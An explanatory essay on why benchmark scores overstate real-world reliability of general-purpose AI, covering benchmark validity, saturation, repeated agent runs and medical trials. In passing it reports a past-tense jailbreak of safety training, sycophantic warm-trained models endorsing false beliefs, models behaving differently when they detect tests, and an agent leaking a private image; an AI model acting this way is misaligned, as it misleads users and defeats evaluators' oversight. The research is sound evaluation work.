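# Measuring how reliable general-purpose AI is in real-world use

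## Why a good test score does not settle whether an AI system is reliable

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task in many settings, such as chatbots and coding agents. Reliability is how consistently such a system performs its intended function. Before release, developers and outside researchers test these systems largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allow models to be compared. People then use the same systems in hospitals, law offices and software teams, where the tasks vary and often nobody measures how well the systems perform. How far benchmark results carry over to such settings is an open problem that appears in both editions of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park.

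### The bar exam

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case from law. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Some lawyers trusted that result and began using the model in their work. Those who used it without adequate oversight faced professional consequences for its errors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its mistakes should not be used to judge current models. But people can still go from trusting a test score to relying on a model in daily work, whatever the model or test.

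The pass itself was real. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito reported a combined score of 297, well above even Arizona's high threshold of 273, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. The trouble lies in the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the score comes near the 90th only on charts from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower. Martínez then placed the same GPT-4 score among other groups of candidates:

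| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th percentile | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | 15th |

The figures for first-time test-takers and for those who passed are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers behind the original figure reject the lower ranking. But every row of the table compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different group of test-takers.

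A lawyer would not have learned much even from an agreed percentile. Martínez points out that the exam covers general law and not the doctrine of any particular state, and that its multiple-choice questions, worth half the marks, do not resemble a practising lawyer's tasks. Human candidates also sit the exam without books, while a model can draw on much of what it absorbed from its training text. A lawyer needs to know how often the model's briefs will cite precedents that do not exist, one of the failures Bengio lists, but multiple-choice questions give a model almost no chance to make that mistake.

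### The claim in the 2025 report

The bar exam is one example in section 2.2.1 of the 2025 report, where Bengio makes a broader argument. People put general-purpose AI to so many uses that nobody can foresee or track all the ways it will fail. Tests before release miss failures that appear only in use, such as reliance on outdated information, a fault that may stay hidden until the world has moved on from the training data. The techniques for measuring reliability are not robust either, and this weakness spreads: a developer who cannot dependably measure how often a model invents facts also cannot show that a remedy has made it invent fewer. Finally, the lack of standard requirements for testing and documenting models makes it difficult for outsiders to verify what developers claim about them. (Standards bodies have since begun to propose some.)

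Almost by definition, nobody can list every use of a product that accepts any text, and better science will not change that. Measurement was also weak and standards were missing in early 2025, but both can improve. Bengio also partly blames companies' incentive to release products before anyone has adequately evaluated them.

The 2025 report defines reliability as a system's "ability to consistently perform its intended function". In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, and their glossary adds that it must do so in the circumstances for which its makers designed it. The later definition states whose intentions count, which the earlier one left implicit. A developer may intend a helpful general assistant while a lawyer intends a source of accurate citations, and the same system can serve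 one purpose well and the other badly.

On either definition, reliability is relative to a use. The claim "This model is 95% reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies what the model is used for and under what conditions. Those conditions make up the deployment context, meaning the users, tasks, data, tools, oversight and stakes of one particular use. A benchmark fixes its tasks in advance, which makes it good for comparing models but also makes it different from any actual deployment context.

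### Why scores and real use come apart

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and in real use. They give three reasons for it.

A test has construct validity when it measures the ability its makers claim it measures, and many benchmarks fall short of this. A multiple-choice format, for instance, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, so that its score partly reflects memorization. In some experiments, however, models have scored below their real ability.

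Benchmark scores may also fail to predict behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores, however, stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts. The experiment shows that a benchmark can miss a very large change in reliability, and that an adjustment of tone seemingly unrelated to safety can cause one, but it does not show how often something like this happens in commercial products.

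The remaining reason is that nobody anticipates every failure. Researchers found that they could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A tester can add past-tense requests to the next benchmark, but that won't show what other failures the benchmark misses. Better test design can greatly reduce mismeasurement, but it can do much less about failures that no one has thought of, so somebody has to watch for those while the system is in use.

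Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, with fewer invented facts, and that companies have deployed them far more widely as a result. But mistakes remain common on more complex tasks, and no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical fields require. The tools for measuring reliability have not kept up. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from laboratories, universities and governments, calls reliability the "underserved frontier". The problems it lists include tests that run on a fraction of the computing power of real deployments and benchmarks graded by experts whom the models have already surpassed.

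### Distribution shift

Part of the gap between an AI system's test score and its reliability in use arises because the cases it handles in use differ from those in its training or tests. Researchers call this distribution shift.

Take an invented model that succeeds on 98% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones. Its overall success rate is the average of those two figures, weighted by how common each kind of request is. On a benchmark with 90% routine and 10% unusual requests, it scores

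0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

In a workplace where half the requests are unusual, it manages

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%.

Nothing about the model has changed, yet failures have gone from about 6 in every 100 requests to 21.

If the developer publishes both success rates, buyers can redo the calculation for their own mix of requests. Each extra percentage point of unusual requests lowers the success rate by 0.38 points, so a buyer who needs 90% can accept a mix with up to about 21% unusual requests. If the developer publishes only the 94.2%, buyers can't do this calculation. A model that succeeds on 94.2% of both kinds of request would get that score on the test and in the workplace, but a model that succeeds on 100% of routine requests and 42% of unusual ones would get the same test score and drop to 71% in the workplace.

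Separate success rates for common and unusual questions help, but the rate for unusual questions rests on few examples. A 500-question benchmark with this mix contains only 50 of them. If a system gets 30 of those right, its true success rate on unusual questions could plausibly be between roughly 46% and 74%, which would put its workplace success rate between 72% and 86%.

In practice, accuracy can vary between kinds of request by much more than in the invented case. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A benchmark with only questions about American culture would not give an Ethiopian buyer the second rate needed for the calculation.

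The problem is harder when the success rates themselves change. The calculation above assumed that 98% and 60% would still hold in the workplace, and often there is no reason to think so. Bengio and colleagues note that accuracy on maths problems can fall significantly when someone adds irrelevant information to the question, and that a website's pop-up advertisement can derail an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Workplaces are full of irrelevant information and interruptions. Suppose these lower the invented model's success rate to 90% on routine requests and 40% on unusual ones. Its overall success rate is then 65%, but the buyer's recalculation still gives 79%. The buyer can't find this error by reworking the benchmark results, because the benchmark contains no requests made under those conditions. The buyer has to test the system in the workplace or measure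 how it performs after installation.

The mix of requests can also shift because a model improves. Suppose the next version succeeds on 99% of routine requests and 70% of unusual ones, for a benchmark score of 96.1%. Staff notice the improvement and give it harder work, until 80% of their requests are unusual. Their success rate is now 75.8%, lower than before, even though the model is better at both kinds of request. This is one way a particular office could see more failures even if the general improvement that Bengio and colleagues describe is real.

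### Models, products and the people around them

Benchmarks usually test a model rather than the product people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. These additions can make the product more reliable than the model alone, for instance by letting it look up a fact that the model would otherwise have to recall. They can also introduce failures that no test of the model would reveal. In one documented case, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

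In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the 2025 report, Dobbe (2025) argues that even the product is too small a unit. Dobbe works in system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. The 2025 report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and filters. Dobbe argues that this covers only the technical part of a larger system, which also includes operators, users, the people whom decisions affect, and the organisation's protocols and work instructions. The narrow definition hides remedies such as training requirements, changed procedures or a ban on certain uses. The 2026 edition, for which Dobbe was an informal reviewer, still defines a system by its technical components alone, but its glossary now has an entry for the "deployment environment", which includes the institutional context.

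Dobbe's main complaint is that people mistake reliability for safety. Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A system can do harm while working perfectly. For example, an accurate facial recognition system will reliably single out the people a malicious user wants to marginalise. A system that makes errors can also be used safely if other safeguards keep those errors from causing harm. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but fresh measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

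The distinction holds up, with two reservations. First, Dobbe treats reliability as something engineers can assess in a component, such as a model, in isolation. That works for a valve, which has one job, but a general-purpose model has no single job, so its reliability depends on context nearly as much as its safety does. Second, Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, specialised models. The point that no model is safe in isolation is not enough to support this conclusion. It also requires Dobbe's premise that these models are too complex and opaque for anyone to design adequate protections around them, which is much more open to dispute.

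The aviation example also depends on someone being in a position to catch the error. In the workplace described earlier, the invented model fails on 21 requests in 100. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, about 2 get through. The same model fails on about 6 in 100 of the benchmark's easier mix of requests, and with no reviewer all 6 get through. So using the model where it fails more often can be safer if someone checks its work. But people tend to accept the output of automated systems without enough scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, 10 or 11 get through. With agents, people also have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

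## What benchmarks and controlled experiments show

A benchmark helps people choose between models only while their scores on it differ clearly, and models can improve so quickly that this doesn't last long. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Tools probably account for part of the gain, and a better model could still score clearly higher.

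### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models on each leaderboard with the variation expected from chance alone. A score s on n questions has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), and the standard error of the gap combines those of the two scores. R is the gap divided by its standard error, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error and close to 0 when it is several times larger. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

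That count depends heavily on one choice. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would look unsaturated almost whatever their scores. Take a benchmark with 10,000 questions on which the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%. The formula treats it as having 100 questions, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.044.

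R is then 0.02 / 0.044 ≈ 0.45, and the index is about 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000 questions, the standard error is ten times smaller, R is about 4.5 and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with full test sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking by saturation changed little. So the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

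The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum. Five models tied at 30% would get a high value too, a situation that Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Something similar has happened in coding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models score between 71.4% and 72.3% on the DeepSWE benchmark: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the paper's own set of 100 new programming tasks, Opus 5.5 scores 67.3%, Astra 63.7%, Gemini 40.0% and DeepSeek somewhere between 32% and 34%. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose those tasks for their difficulty and gave partial credit, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, a buyer who assumed from the DeepSWE tie that the four models were interchangeable would probably have been wrong.

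Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are kept secret so that models cannot memorize them. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy reduces saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was weak. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula for saturation.

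Saturation can also be a good sign. If five models all score near the top of a benchmark, they may have mastered the task it is meant to test, provided the benchmark is a sound measure of that task.

### What a score measures

A benchmark lacks construct validity if models can score well without the ability it is meant to test, or score badly despite having it. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Its tasks come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, and it grades a model's solution with the tests that came with the original fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Such tests can reject correct solutions that differ from the original fix, or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published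 fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. In July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were also broken.

Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to avoid these faults by having experienced engineers write new tasks and by checking the graders before any model saw the tasks. Each grader had to give full marks to the engineer's own solution and none to unchanged code. The graders for 35 tasks also had to accept a different valid solution, and the graders for 30 had to reject a deliberate cheat. These checks make a high score much more likely to reflect working code, but the engineers still had to decide which tasks to include.

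The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the similar questions it could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, therefore separates two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider class of similar questions. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 86%, because the model might score higher or lower on another 200 questions of the same kind.

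NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the higher-ranked one might lose its lead on a new set of questions. The statistical model that Keller and colleagues recommend can also reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, and more of the variation came from some questions being harder than others. But generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift.

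A sound benchmark can also miss a serious fault because it tests something else. The experiment on warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues cite is the work of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models from 2024 on the result. They then asked the original and retrained models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The average increases in errors across models and tasks are mostly near or below the bottom of the headline range of 10 to 30 percentage points:

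| What the user's message contained | Average increase in errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. To check whether warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer.

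The questions that exposed the problem also came from benchmarks, including the well-known TriviaQA and MedQA. A developer could therefore have found this fault by running the right benchmark, and would have seen more of it by adding a sentence about the user's mood, but it is hard to know in advance which benchmark and which sentence to use. A test is also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often.

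### Repeated and altered runs

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task under fixed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attempts and altered the conditions. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer-service requests, such as changing an airline booking or issuing a refund.

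Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What they measured | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same | Five runs of every task | Outcomes vary in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds when conditions change | Five paraphrases of each instruction, tool faults with a 20% probability, and changed data formats | Most models cope well with faults and formats, but many do worse on paraphrases |
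| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is a guide to its success | The agent rates its confidence after each task | Calibration has improved noticeably |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | An AI judge reviews the record of each task | Recent models break far fewer rules |

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured whether agents were more confident when they succeeded than when they failed. Newer models generally did better on this measure on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Switching to a newer model would therefore not necessarily make it safer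 to have staff check only an agent's least confident results.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are by taking its success rate p on each task, calculating (2p − 1)² and averaging the result over all tasks. For example, two hypothetical agents might both succeed 80% of the time on average. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so p is 1 or 0 on every task and its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks, while the second does so on only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

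A benchmark that reports average success would rank these agents equal, but they suit different jobs. A company can learn which requests the steady agent gets wrong and send those to staff. The erratic agent is a poor choice for issuing refunds, because any request might go wrong and the mistake takes effect at once. But it is the better choice when a program can check the results and discard failures. With five attempts at each task, it will succeed at least once on more than 99.9% of tasks, while the steady agent will still succeed on only 80%.

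The formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that always fails, so a consistency score means little without the average success rate. The erratic agent's score of 0.36 assumes a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, the same agent would score about 0.49 on average, because some tasks would look steadier than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, so if anything, they underestimated the inconsistency. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it, which may make those models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

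Over the period Rabanser and colleagues studied, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each, and its τ-bench results rest on just 26 tasks. The team dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the marking key. The same agents were significantly more accurate on the remaining tasks than on all 50. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, warns against mistaking corrections of this kind for real progress.

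### Results for newer models

Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 run newer models repeatedly on the same tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers work in business software, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) auditing, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) business workflows. The table compares each model's average success rate with the share of tasks it completes successfully every time. For the workflow tasks, that share is an estimate based on each task's success rate.

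| Benchmark | Model | Runs | Average success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 66% | 31% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |
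| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 59.2% | 25.4% |

Newer models are still inconsistent, but much less so than the erratic agent. If Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of success on every audit task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only about 5% of them. It actually does so on 44%, so its failures must be concentrated on particular tasks. Consistency also depends on the type of task. Requiring success on every run lowers GPT-6 Astra's score by 31 points over eight runs of the audit tasks, but by only 11 points over twenty runs of the workflow tasks.

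Models succeed less often on harder tasks, and they don't always repeat the successes they have. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. With only one run, any of the other 12 could have counted as a success.

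Runs close together in time may understate the variation that users will meet. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on engineering problems altered to have no solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The results of two other models hardly changed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model behind the service or whether Opus 5 had always varied this much. In either case, a customer who had tested the model only in the first three runs would have greatly overestimated how many flawed problems it would reject in the later one.

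### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

Perhaps researchers should concentrate on making models more capable and let reliability follow, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without ever being wrong. The formula for outcome consistency partly supports this. At a given average success rate, consistency is lowest when an agent has the same chance of success on every task. That minimum is 0.36 for an average of 80%, 0.81 for 95% and 0.96 for 99%, so there is less room for inconsistency as models approach perfect scores.

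Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect models, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder ones. In the meantime, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the newer results on the workflow tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same average, but Astra is nearly twice as likely to succeed twenty times in a row.

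The best evidence on the other side comes from Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine models on six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to graduate-level science, and presented each question in 24 ways, for instance with different wording or added noise. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, the models gave the same answer every time on 81% to 94% of questions, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if their errors had been random. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task and may not need as much separate measurement.

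The study found that models are generally more robust on tasks that are easy for them. A buyer, though, usually has to choose among several models for one job, and the study found large differences between models on the same task. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of the open model gpt-oss were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The study left out closed commercial models and tasks that involve tools, which most of the newer results cover.

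The evidence on agents is mixed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that involve long chains of requests to other software. Requiring success in all five runs, instead of averaging them, lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 points but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 26.3. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, ranking models by a single attempt gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success in all five. So more capable models are usually more reliable too, and on some tasks the best models are already very consistent. But this doesn't hold everywhere. In the audit results, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are only 3 points apart on average, but 13 points apart when they have to succeed eight times in a row.

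## What trials and observation of real use show

Benchmarks and repeated runs measure how a model does on prepared tasks. Finding out whether it is reliable in a clinic or a software company takes domain-specific validation, which means testing it with the cases, users and outcomes of that field. Realistic cases are the easiest of these to get. Realistic users are harder to get, and following what happens to a patient or a program afterwards is harder still, so many studies use only realistic cases.

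### Realistic medical cases

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Physicians rated the answers on 11 criteria, including safety and fit with the local context, without knowing where the answers came from. Local cases matter because advice that suits a London hospital may call for a test that a Nairobi clinic can't run.

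In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 requests for medical advice. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's, with GPT-4o and Gemini in between. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The percentages also measure bad answers rather than harm, since a patient may ignore a bad answer or misunderstand a good one.

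### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK in a randomised experiment between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

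When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, or at most about 48% of responses. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People chose it about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who had a chatbot and those who didn't.

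The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which a model mentioned at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

For GPT-4o, 29 points were lost because participants left out information or the model misread what they wrote. At least 31 more were lost because participants didn't include the right suggestion in their answers. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of what the model needed. Participants also chose among the chatbots' suggestions only slightly better than random picking would have. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those the participants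 listed.

The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to how well real people did.

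The experiment covered ten common complaints, and the participants felt none of the worry or urgency of a real illness. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks would lead to better results with real users or just widen the gap between the two. Anyone who repeats the experiment with current models will need new scenarios, because the originals are now public and could be in the models' training data.

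### Clinicians in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies GPT-4o in a different role. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may overrule.

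From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues report that it prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% and 48%.

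Achieving that result took a lot of work on things other than the model. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who never saw them. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software had become too slow because so many people were using it at once. The tool's effect grew after engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and managers coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues in resolving warnings.

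The error figures warrant caution for two reasons. The reviewers judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the gain may be better record-keeping rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewers. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

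*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The model was again GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

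| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, rankings and recognition | No added incentives |
| Quality of care, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patients who did badly, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% | 2.2% and 2.0% |

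The last row shows no significant difference in either study. In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, and concluded that any benefit is probably modest. Because only about 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure, the trial couldn't distinguish a large proportional reduction from no effect. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

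The control group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid triggering red warnings, as the share of visits with one fell from 45% to 35%. If clinicians in the control group kept that habit, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

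Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions to follow or depart from the advice were justified 28.4% of the time.

A measure taken after 14 days can also miss real benefits. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. Finding such a defect could benefit the child for decades without changing the count of treatment failures.

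### The study of 300,000 interactions

Bengio and colleagues claim that benchmarks don't predict behaviour, citing a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The source appears to be *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a study of an AI agent that handles patient education, follow-up calls and administrative tasks but doesn't make diagnoses. In a post with nearly the same title, Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, introduced the work as the company's method for validating its own product.

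If that is the source, "real interactions" is misleading. Hippocratic AI describes them as 307,038 "test calls" by 6,234 clinicians it hired, nearly all of them nurses. Clinicians know which symptoms to mention, while more than half the conversations Bean and colleagues examined began with incomplete information. The test calls were therefore probably easier for the agent than calls with real patients would be.

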